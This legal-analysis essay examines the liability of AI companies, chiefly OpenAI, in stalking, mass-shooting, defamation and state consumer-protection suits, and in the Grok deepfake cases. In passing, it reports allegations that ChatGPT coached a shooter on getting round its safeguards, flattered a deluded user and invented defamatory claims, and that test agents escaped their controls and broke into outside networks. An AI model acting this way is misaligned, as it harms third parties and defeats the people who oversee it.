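A woman suing in San Francisco as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI received three warnings about one man. According to her *Complaint*, her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe after months of using ChatGPT that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea. ChatGPT allegedly rated him "a level 10 in sanity" and wrote dozens of mock-clinical reports portraying Doe as an abuser, some of which he sent to her family and colleagues. She describes the warnings as follows:

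- On 28 August 2025 OpenAI's automated system shut his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. OpenAI rejected his appeal that day, but restored the account the next day and apologised for the mistake.
- He then sent OpenAI's safety team a series of frantic emails, one of which linked to a report naming Doe. The team replied with advice about logging in.
- On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself, identified him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. A support worker called her report "extremely serious and troubling". She says she heard nothing more.

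The man then sent Doe death threats. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies. A court found him unfit to stand trial, then ordered his release on 8 April because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time. Doe sued the next day.

Her first claim is negligent entrustment, under which someone who lends a car to a driver they know, or should know, is unfit to drive can be liable for the crash. The rule suits Doe's case because OpenAI controlled the man's access and chose to restore it after taking it away. It also lets her argue that OpenAI acted carelessly, rather than merely failed to rescue her. OpenAI can reply that the rule covers physical things such as cars and guns, whereas a ChatGPT account is a service. It makes a similar argument in the product liability cases.

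Doe had no access to the man's chat logs when she sued. She alleges that his account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" when an employee reviewed it in August. But her evidence for that title is a screenshot he sent her in late September, so the conversation may have started after the review. Her email to OpenAI is firmer evidence, because she has the reply. California's attribution rule probably treats OpenAI as knowing what she reported, even if the support worker never passed it on.

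On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May. Bloomberg Government reports that OpenAI told the court it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the November reply, unless the situation OpenAI meant was the man's release. A temporary order like Kahn's protects someone while the court considers the case, and doesn't decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

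### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI's safety system had flagged her conversations about gun violence, and the company had closed her account in June 2025 without telling the police. She later opened a second account. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the first account believed she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia, which is also suing, alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected the advice (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

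If these allegations are true, OpenAI knew far more than it did in the Florida case, because employees had read the conversations, recognised a danger and proposed an easy precaution, which someone senior refused. The plaintiffs could then argue recklessness, and if the person who refused was an officer or managing agent, they could also ask for punitive damages.

OpenAI says it decided that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. This could be a good defence if the threshold was written down and had sensible reasons behind it, and if someone who had read the conversations applied it. The defence would be weak if an executive had simply wanted to avoid publicity. A rule that requires an "imminent" threat protects many harmless people from a police visit, but it also does not cover an attacker who hasn't yet chosen a date.

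The attack came about eight months after the ban, which gives some support to OpenAI's view that nothing was imminent and also makes causation harder to prove. British Columbia says one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy", but the plaintiffs will have to show what the police would probably have done in response.

They must also show that OpenAI had a duty to make the call. In California, knowing that one person may hurt another doesn't usually create a duty to intervene. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on the state's exception for psychotherapists. *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) established that exception after a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist".

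OpenAI is right about the statute that now governs therapists, but Stacey is arguing by analogy, and the California Supreme Court has recognised new protective relationships before. In 2018, it held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. Stacey's bigger difficulty is that a therapist's duty covers threats against reasonably identifiable victims, and Van Rootselaar may not have named anyone.

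The plaintiffs don't need to prove a special relationship if they can show that ChatGPT made the attack more likely, because a company that adds to a danger owes a duty of ordinary care without one. *Mother Jones* reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

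As with testing, a duty that began only when employees read a conversation would give companies a reason not to look. OpenAI can say in Florida that it could not have known, but that is harder to say about Tumbler Ridge because it had a working review team. Courts could weaken the incentive not to look by also requiring companies to make a reasonable effort to find dangerous users. That would mean more surveillance of private conversations, which would reduce everyone else's privacy.

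There are now 41 Tumbler Ridge suits in federal court in California. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed 30 of them on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. The individual plaintiffs objected that, under the province's wrongful death rules, some families might recover little more than funeral costs. In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss every suit, arguing that it had no duty to warn and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. In early December the judge ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations, as CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. Outsiders may soon be able to judge how alarming they were.

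### Helping a user commit a wrong

Some plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting, which, as in the claim against Google over Character.AI, requires actual knowledge of the wrong.

The leading case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, and a victim's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism statute. They said the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. The companies had no particular knowledge of the nightclub attack, and their algorithms treated the group's posts like any others. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the court similarly held that gun makers weren't aiding traffickers merely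 because they knew some dealers sold guns illegally.

The Florida suits resemble *Taamneh* on knowledge but are stronger on assistance, because ChatGPT writes a new answer to each question, whereas Twitter carried messages that other people had written. One recent suit alleges that ChatGPT drew up a "personalized plan" for a North Carolina woman to murder her husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. *Taamneh* allows a court to accept weaker proof of knowledge when the help was more direct and substantial, so a plaintiff could argue that tailored advice makes up for weak proof of what OpenAI knew. But *Taamneh* still requires conscious participation, and the model's help is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the crime.

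*Cox v. Sony* (2026) goes further in the companies' favour. Record labels had repeatedly told Cox, an internet provider, which subscribers' accounts were being used to share pirated music, and Cox kept many of those subscribers connected. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. The Supreme Court held that a provider is liable for a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. The labels could prove intent by showing that Cox had encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Showing that Cox knew about particular customers and did nothing was not enough.

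OpenAI could compare the man who stalked Doe to one of those subscribers. But *Cox* is a copyright case, and Doe's claims are for negligence and defective design, neither of which requires OpenAI to have wanted the harm. Cox also supplied only an internet connection, whereas ChatGPT allegedly wrote the reports. The ruling should matter most if a plaintiff tries to hold a chatbot company responsible for a user's wrong based only on the company's knowledge.

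### Incitement, threats and the free-speech defence

The First Amendment also requires proof of a mental state before a court can punish some kinds of dangerous speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of "revengeance" at a rally. The Court held that a state can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. A chatbot's words would almost never meet this test, because someone at the company would have to have intended them to cause a crime, and most of the conversations in these lawsuits took place well before the violence.

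*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) sets a lower bar for threats. Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted messages, some imagining her death. The court held that prosecutors must prove the speaker was at least reckless about whether the other person would take the words as a threat of violence. In Doe's case, this test would apply most naturally to the man who sent the threats. To apply it to OpenAI, a prosecutor would need to show that someone at the company knew ChatGPT was helping him frighten her and let it continue.

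Chatbot companies want to use these cases to defend against negligence claims. OpenAI argues that conversations with ChatGPT deserve the same protection as books and video games. The argument starts from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which established that awarding damages for speech can violate the First Amendment just as a criminal penalty can. If courts could award damages whenever a reasonable person would have foreseen misuse, publishers of crime novels and chemistry textbooks would have to censor themselves. On this argument, a plaintiff must therefore prove the kind of intent that *Brandenburg* requires, and carelessness isn't enough.

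In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three girls shot dead by a classmate in Kentucky sued the makers of violent games, films and websites he had used. A federal appeals court rejected the claims, partly because making producers pay for what their ideas might lead someone to do would raise constitutional problems.

The protection has limits. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld a negligence verdict for the driver's family and rejected the station's free-speech defence. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that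 it intended criminals to use the book, and OpenAI will not make a similar concession.

Plaintiffs reply that they are challenging the product's design and the company's conduct. The Florida widow has told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. (In the Character.AI case, the judge left open whether a chatbot's output is speech at all.)

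How well this reply works depends on the claim. Restoring a man's account after a safety ban is a decision about access, and Doe could challenge it without asking the court to judge any opinion ChatGPT expressed. The same is true of a decision not to call the police, although OpenAI might argue that a duty to report would compel it to speak. Design is much harder to separate from speech if the only alleged defect is that ChatGPT agrees with dangerous people. A court would then have to decide what ChatGPT should have said, which is close to what happened in *James*. So if OpenAI wins on free speech, the claims about accounts and reporting have the best chance of surviving.

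### *Walters v. OpenAI* and false statements

Defamation law already requires proof of fault. In the United States, a private person must usually prove at least that the defendant was negligent about whether a statement was true. A public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. (Despite the name, this has nothing to do with spite, and it differs from "malice" in California's punitive damages law.)

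Mark Walters, the Georgia radio host, lost under both standards. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who writes about guns, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link, but when Riehl tried again, it made up a complaint accusing Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before. Within about an hour and a half he had established that the story was false, and he never published it.

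Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it had released ChatGPT knowing that it made mistakes. Cason thought that holding OpenAI liable for this would amount to liability without fault. OpenAI had presented evidence of its work to reduce errors, and Walters hadn't shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently. On actual malice, Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the statement about Walters, let alone that it was false, and knowing that ChatGPT made mistakes in general was not enough.

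OpenAI's warnings about errors were evidence that it had taken care, and they supported Cason's separate finding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

The warnings might protect a company less in another case, because Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant may simply believe the answer. It would also be odd if a company could advertise its model as reliable and then avoid every defamation claim with a disclaimer. A general warning is also a weak defense when the company has been told about a particular falsehood and keeps repeating it. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta on that theory in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot kept linking him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol after he complained. Meta settled that August,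 so no court decided whether his complaints had given it the necessary knowledge.

The regional court in Hamburg reached a very different result from *Walters* in September 2025, when it issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated Grok's statement as xAI's own. German law doesn't require proof of fault for an order to stop repeating a falsehood, so Campact didn't have to show what anyone at xAI knew. Campact would have needed to prove fault to claim damages, so the difference from American law is smaller than it first appears.

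### Florida's criminal investigation

According to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026), Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began investigating OpenAI before he filed the state's civil suit, and expanded the investigation to consider criminal charges. Mall's complaint quotes him as saying, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder."

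But ChatGPT isn't a person, so a prosecutor would have to look for a guilty human. Florida treats someone who helps with a crime as if they had committed it. The jury must find beyond reasonable doubt that the helper consciously intended the crime to happen, and that they did or said something that was meant to assist it and actually did. For the university shooting, the prosecutor would have to prove that someone at OpenAI intended the gunman to kill, and none of the allegations described here comes close to showing that.

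Manslaughter by culpable negligence is a more realistic charge. It requires a gross and flagrant disregard for human life, but the prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted a death or knew about this gunman. The best evidence would be test results showing that ChatGPT readily helped people plan killings, together with proof that an executive decided to release it anyway. The prosecutor would still have to persuade a jury that OpenAI caused the deaths even though the gunman acted deliberately. OpenAI would again argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's output.

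In September 2026 Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, as WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports. The proposal suggests he sees a gap in current law, although prosecutors often ask for clearer statutes even when they think they could win without them. The new penalties couldn't apply to OpenAI over the university shooting, because the US Constitution forbids states from punishing conduct under a criminal law passed afterwards.

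## Regulators and statutes: when intent matters and when it does not

Uthmeier's civil suit against OpenAI should be much easier to win than a prosecution. The suit relies heavily on consumer-protection law, under which a company can be liable for a misleading claim even if everyone who worked on the claim believed it.

### Deception without intent

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. States have similar statutes, and many of their courts follow the FTC's reading.

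Suppose Larkin advertises its chatbot as "safe for teenagers". Its head of marketing took the phrase from the one-page launch summary and honestly believed it, while the tester's result sat unread in the database. A family suing for fraud would have to show that someone at Larkin knew the claim was false or didn't care whether it was true. Even if the marketer and the tester never spoke, an attorney general would need only the advertisement, proof of how the chatbot behaved and evidence of what parents would take the phrase to mean.

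A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before it makes one. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000. This rule removes some of the incentive not to test, because if Larkin avoids learning about a danger, it can't then advertise that the danger is absent.

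Unfairness is a separate charge that doesn't require a false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and the practice's benefits don't outweigh that injury. None of these elements depends on the company's intent, and the weighing of injury against benefits resembles the Hand formula.

The company's state of mind matters more when a state asks for money or accuses the company of hiding something.

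| What the state wants to establish | What it must prove about the company's mind |
|---|---|
| A misleading safety claim, to get a court order | Nothing |
| An omission (Arizona, Iowa) | The company meant people to rely on the concealment |
| A civil penalty (Arizona, Florida) | The company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was deceptive or unfair |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | The company knew the statement was false and meant people to act on it |

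Arizona and Florida call the conduct in the third row "wilful", although a company that should have known is only negligent under the definitions used earlier. The headline of Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quotes an accusation of "willful, dangerous, reckless, and unlawful conduct". A court could find a wilful violation without deciding whether OpenAI wanted the harm, though a reader might take "willful" to mean that it did.

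How a statute counts violations can matter more than the defendant's mental state. If 200,000 teenagers in Florida saw Larkin's advertisement and each one counted as a violation, the maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation would total $2 billion. Iowa allows $40,000 per violation, but repeating the same conduct with more people doesn't by itself create more violations there, so Larkin might owe no more than $40,000 for one advertisement.

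### Reaching the records before trial

Regulators can demand a company's internal documents much earlier than a bereaved family, which usually sees none until its case reaches discovery. An FTC civil investigative demand compels a company to produce documents, answer questions in writing or testify, and many state attorneys general have similar powers. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated". Companies can ask the agency or a court to narrow a demand.

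Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to file special reports even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025, the FTC used this power to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI for its chatbot inquiry. It asked how they test for harm before and after release, how they approve characters and how they make money from engagement. Investigators would learn from truthful answers whether a company had looked for a danger and who had seen the result.

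The FTC does not appear to have published a report from that inquiry, but it has reportedly begun a more pointed one. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October 2026. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, so the agency could compare what the companies advertised with what they knew. Even if it finds deception, it generally can't collect a civil penalty for a first violation of section 5, so the states are the bigger financial threat.

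States have been gathering evidence too. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by The Innovation Attorney, reports that a group of them subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026. In August, after one of OpenAI's experimental models broke into outside networks, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to Altman and blamed the company's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe. A plaintiff seeking punitive damages would have to prove unwillingness, but a state suing over a misleading safety claim would not have to prove which it was. The Iowa Attorney General's office, which led the group, said it had also asked OpenAI to preserve relevant documents and protect whistleblowers. A letter can't compel OpenAI to do either, but it would make any later deletion of documents very hard to excuse.

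The value of these powers depends on what companies hand over. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on that allegation. A state can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time. The material regulators obtain is often confidential, so a victim's family may learn of it only if a state quotes it in a complaint.

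### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida's June 2026 suit makes ten claims against five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The claims include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation, so Florida can fail to prove intent and still win on several of them. The state seeks damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation. It also wants the court to bar OpenAI from collecting children's data without parental consent and from calling ChatGPT safe, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

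Florida's *Complaint* objects to OpenAI presenting ChatGPT as safe. It opens with the words "Not so" and cites the company's web page on parental controls. OpenAI can answer that a broad assurance of safety is too vague to be false. Courts call such boasts puffery, and reasonable consumers aren't supposed to rely on them. The states therefore need more specific statements, and the eight complaints of October supply several. The table draws on the accounts by Bernard and Hendrix and Zweifel-Keegan.

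| What OpenAI told the public | Why the states call it misleading | Strength as a deception claim |
|---|---|---|
| Its products are trustworthy and reliable | ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice | Weak if the claim is vague or the errors are rare |
| The app suits users aged 12 or 13 and over | Children received harmful replies, and the guardrails are easy to get around | Strong, because parents use age ratings to choose apps |
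| It would devote more of its computing power to safety research | It did not keep the pledge | Specific, but parents may not have cared |
| It is a non-profit | It has largely abandoned that status | Depends on the date of the statement |
| People oversee its models | Agents under test escaped their controls | Specific, and OpenAI has admitted to incidents |

The exact wording of OpenAI's computing pledge matters. Florida alleges that OpenAI spent 1–2% of its computing power on safety after promising 20%, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. But in July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. If its capacity had since grown tenfold, 2% of the new total would equal 20% of the old one. The states would need the actual figures to show that OpenAI broke its promise. Even if it did, OpenAI may have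 meant to keep the promise when it made it, so to prove a lie the states would want evidence of what its executives were planning in 2023.

The states rely on whistleblowers, chat logs and OpenAI's own statements as evidence of what the company knew. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of having "knowingly released" a dangerous product and suppressed internal warnings. Florida also alleges that Altman cut short GPT-4o's safety testing, an accusation also made in the Raine case. Zweifel-Keegan calls the states' shared evidence "limited", which seems fair for now.

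Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, has also used a remark that Altman made to Politico that October. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Bird replied that the attorneys general "refuse to accept that". The remark is poor evidence of wilfulness. A car maker could truthfully say the same about road deaths, and Altman didn't mention any particular danger or any statement OpenAI had made to consumers. The remark might still hurt OpenAI with a jury if the judge admits it.

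The claim against Altman personally requires more proof of his state of mind. According to The Innovation Attorney, Florida's statute makes an officer liable for directing a deceptive practice or knowingly permitting one. A marketing page he never saw would not be enough. On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction against him and the company, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).

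The eight states filed separately partly because their statutes differ. Nebraska's attorney general told reporters he wanted Nebraska parents on the jury. Arizona's five claims rest entirely on consumer-protection law and allege false statements, the hidden use of flattery and human mannerisms to make users dependent, inadequate testing and age checks, unlicensed professional advice, and insecure testing of agents. Because the claim about flattery and human mannerisms concerns an omission, Arizona has to prove that OpenAI intended people to rely on the concealment. Arkansas adds claims of negligence, nuisance and defective design, and Iowa asks for higher penalties for harm to older residents.

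Montana's privacy claim is the most unusual. The state's law bans using a design feature to significantly increase a child's use of a service without consent. A memo that set a target for longer conversations is weak evidence of intent in an injury case, but it could prove much of Montana's claim, because the law forbids the increase in use itself.

The suits seek up to $50,000 per violation, the deletion of user data and limits on testing advanced models, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading" protections for different ages and that "no system can be perfect". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails, in August. OpenAI also said that state policies should apply to the whole industry. The protections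 could help it resist an injunction, but they don't show that its earlier claims were true. Its admission that no system is perfect helps only if consumers saw a similar caveat next to the claims of safety.

Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October under its consumer-protection laws (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California followed in November with a suit that calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). California's complaint concerns the testing of agents and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards while "knowingly" developing models without adequate ones. The state's claim under the unfair competition statute doesn't require knowledge, although a judge considers wilfulness when setting the penalty. Its nuisance claim may require knowledge. In *People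 v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about lead paint, a California appeals court held that the makers were liable for nuisance only if they knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint.

### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging "harmful, explicit, and psychologically manipulative interactions with minors" (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026, *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*). The state's consumer-protection statute covers unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices. To get a court order, the state doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company wanted to manipulate children, but it must prove wilfulness to get the usual penalty of up to $2,000 per violation.

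Character.AI stopped minors from using open-ended chats in November 2025, before Kentucky sued. The company can argue that this leaves little for an injunction to fix. Kentucky can reply that the company could reverse a voluntary change, and that penalties concern its earlier conduct. The timing of the change may matter most for wilfulness, because Megan Garcia had sued over her son's death more than a year earlier. Kentucky could argue that, from the time of her lawsuit, the company knew enough about the danger to act faster.

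### Laws that choose a mental state

Consumer-protection statutes are old and general. Legislators writing rules specifically for AI have made very different choices about what a company must know or intend before it breaks them.

| Law or proposal | State of mind | Easier to prove | Harder to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas's TRAIGA | Intent | A written instruction to encourage harm | Anything that began as a side effect |
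| EU AI Act, Article 5 | None about the harm, if the system has the banned effect | The effect, from tests and usage data | That it seriously impaired people's decisions |
| California's SB 243 | None for the suicide protocol; knowledge of age for the rules on children | That the company had no protocol | That it knew a user was a minor |
| GUARD Act (federal proposal) | Knowledge or reckless disregard | A launch after a clear warning | A danger that nobody tested for |
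| AI LEAD Act (federal proposal) | None for some claims, lack of reasonable care for others | A dangerous design | That the design caused the injury |

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. Larkin's executives would almost certainly escape liability under the act, because they accepted the deaths but did not aim to cause them. OpenAI would have a similar defence even if the Raines proved that the company had told ChatGPT to keep talking about suicide. Texas therefore had a reason to use its consumer-protection laws against OpenAI.

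TRAIGA also bans intentional discrimination, but a worse outcome for one group doesn't prove intent on its own. The healthcare algorithm that Hilbert describes, which used past costs as a stand-in for medical need, would probably not breach this ban. The act protects some companies that discover a violation through their own testing, which gives them a reason to look for problems.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain manipulative systems if they have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Another ban, on exploiting people's age, disability or social situation, uses the same phrase. A regulator can therefore start with a system's effects on people. The first ban also refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and a company could argue that this word requires intent. Under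 the European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines, however, the ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate people without its provider intending it. A chatbot that learned to flatter users because they approved of it could be covered, but only if it appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed decision, which ordinary sycophancy may not do.

Intent matters again in Article 99 of the EU AI Act, which covers fines. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the authority must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million in both cases. A leaked order to manipulate users would push the fine towards that maximum, while promptly correcting an honest mistake would reduce it. Leaving intent to the penalty stage seems sensible, because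 the authority can stop a harmful practice before it knows who is to blame.

SB 243 has applied since January 2026 to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. The operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. Anyone can check whether a published protocol exists, but proving that a poor one breaks the law is much harder. An injured user can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The operator owes extra duties to users it "knows" are minors, such as a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. A company could try to avoid these duties by never checking ages, and the same incentive to avoid knowledge discourages safety testing.

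Both federal proposals date from autumn 2025. As introduced, the GUARD Act would bar AI companions for minors and fine anyone up to $100,000 for offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide or draws minors into sexual conduct. The AI LEAD Act would let injured people sue developers under federal product liability rules. According to Opsahl, Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach complained in October 2026 that Congress had more than 150 bills on the subject and that most had not received even a committee vote.

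### Should a ban require intent?

The best argument for requiring intent is that developers can't predict everything a general-purpose model will say. If a law punished every harmful effect, a company could face a heavy fine because one user in ten million got around its safeguards. Under an intent rule, honest companies know how to stay within the law. The rule also limits attorneys general who might otherwise go after a company because its chatbot expresses political views they dislike. Texas legislators considered a broader bill built around reasonable care before passing TRAIGA, and they could argue that negligence law still covers careless companies.

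A rule that requires intent misses the most common problem, which is harm that follows from some other goal, such as longer conversations, even when staff clearly saw the danger. It also gives companies a reason to write less down, because it is hard to enforce without a document that states the aim. Negligence law helps only people who can afford to sue and can prove their case, whereas a regulator could act before anyone is hurt.

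An intent requirement makes sense for prison sentences and outright bans with severe penalties. It is a poor choice for the only AI-specific rule on self-harm, because almost nothing in the cases against OpenAI or Character.AI would violate such a rule. The drawback of the Article 5 approach is that companies must worry about effects they didn't foresee. Legislators can reduce that burden by requiring significant harm and reserving the largest fines for deliberate conduct, as the EU has done.

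### Grok's images of real people

Grok's sexualised images are a good test of these laws because xAI advertised some of the relevant features. In August 2025 it released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for adult content. A journalist at The Verge soon found that the setting produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. Consumer groups asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate. The Washington Post later reported that safety staff at X had warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce sexual images of children and celebrities.

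In late December X added a button that let people use Grok to edit pictures posted on the site, and many used it to undress women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate was based on a sample of 20,000 images and included images of people in swimwear, so it doesn't show how many were illegal.

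On 9 January 2026 the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it had blocked Grok's account there from editing real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot, often telling it that the person in the picture had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month.

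The spicy setting shows that xAI wanted adult content, but not that it wanted images of people who hadn't consented, and the company's own policy banned pornographic depictions of real people. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. Recklessness is easier to argue than intent, especially for the days after 9 January, when the company knew what users were doing and still let subscribers do it. The company could call the subscriber-only limit an emergency measure while engineers built a better one, but victims are harmed just as much when the person who made the image is a paying subscriber.

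TRAIGA bans developing a system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The ban would almost certainly not apply to Grok, however many such images it made, because Grok also writes code and answers questions.

California's deepfake law is better suited to the case. Since January 2026 it has covered anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids the making of such images. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation on 14 January, noting that xAI had used the spicy mode in its marketing, and two days later ordered the company to stop. The warnings and the subscriber-only period could decide the case under that law, because they bear on whether xAI acted knowingly or recklessly.

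British and EU regulators first examined X's oversight of its service. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It is asking whether X assessed the risks before significantly changing its service, and whether it acted to remove illegal images quickly and keep users from seeing them. X could breach these duties even if no one wanted the images or knew about any of them. But Ofcom said it could not investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images, because of the way the act treats chatbots.

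On 26 January the European Commission opened a similar case under the Digital Services Act. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features in the EU. The Commission said those risks "seem to have materialised". It can fine a company under the act only for an intentional or negligent breach. A missing risk assessment would be strong evidence of negligence, since X had a legal duty to make one.

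The French inquiry is criminal. Paris prosecutors searched X's offices on 3 February and summoned Musk to a voluntary interview in April. The suspected offences include complicity in possessing sexual images of minors and the spread of sexual deepfakes. X denied wrongdoing. None of these steps, in France or elsewhere, was a finding of fault. Under French law, an accomplice must have helped knowingly, and a company is liable only if one of its governing bodies or representatives committed the offence on its behalf. The French prosecutors therefore have the most to prove about what individuals at X knew. A message showing that a senior manager discussed the images but left the feature on would help them more than an estimate of how many images Grok made.

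## AI agents that act without instruction

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by running code and reacting to the results. In several incidents during 2026, agents broke into outside organisations' computers. The developers say nobody at their companies had asked for this or knew it was happening. In the Grok case, French prosecutors can look for a manager who knew about the images and left the feature on. Intent is harder to prove when an agent acts without instruction, but the developers have published unusually detailed reports of these incidents.

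### The break-ins

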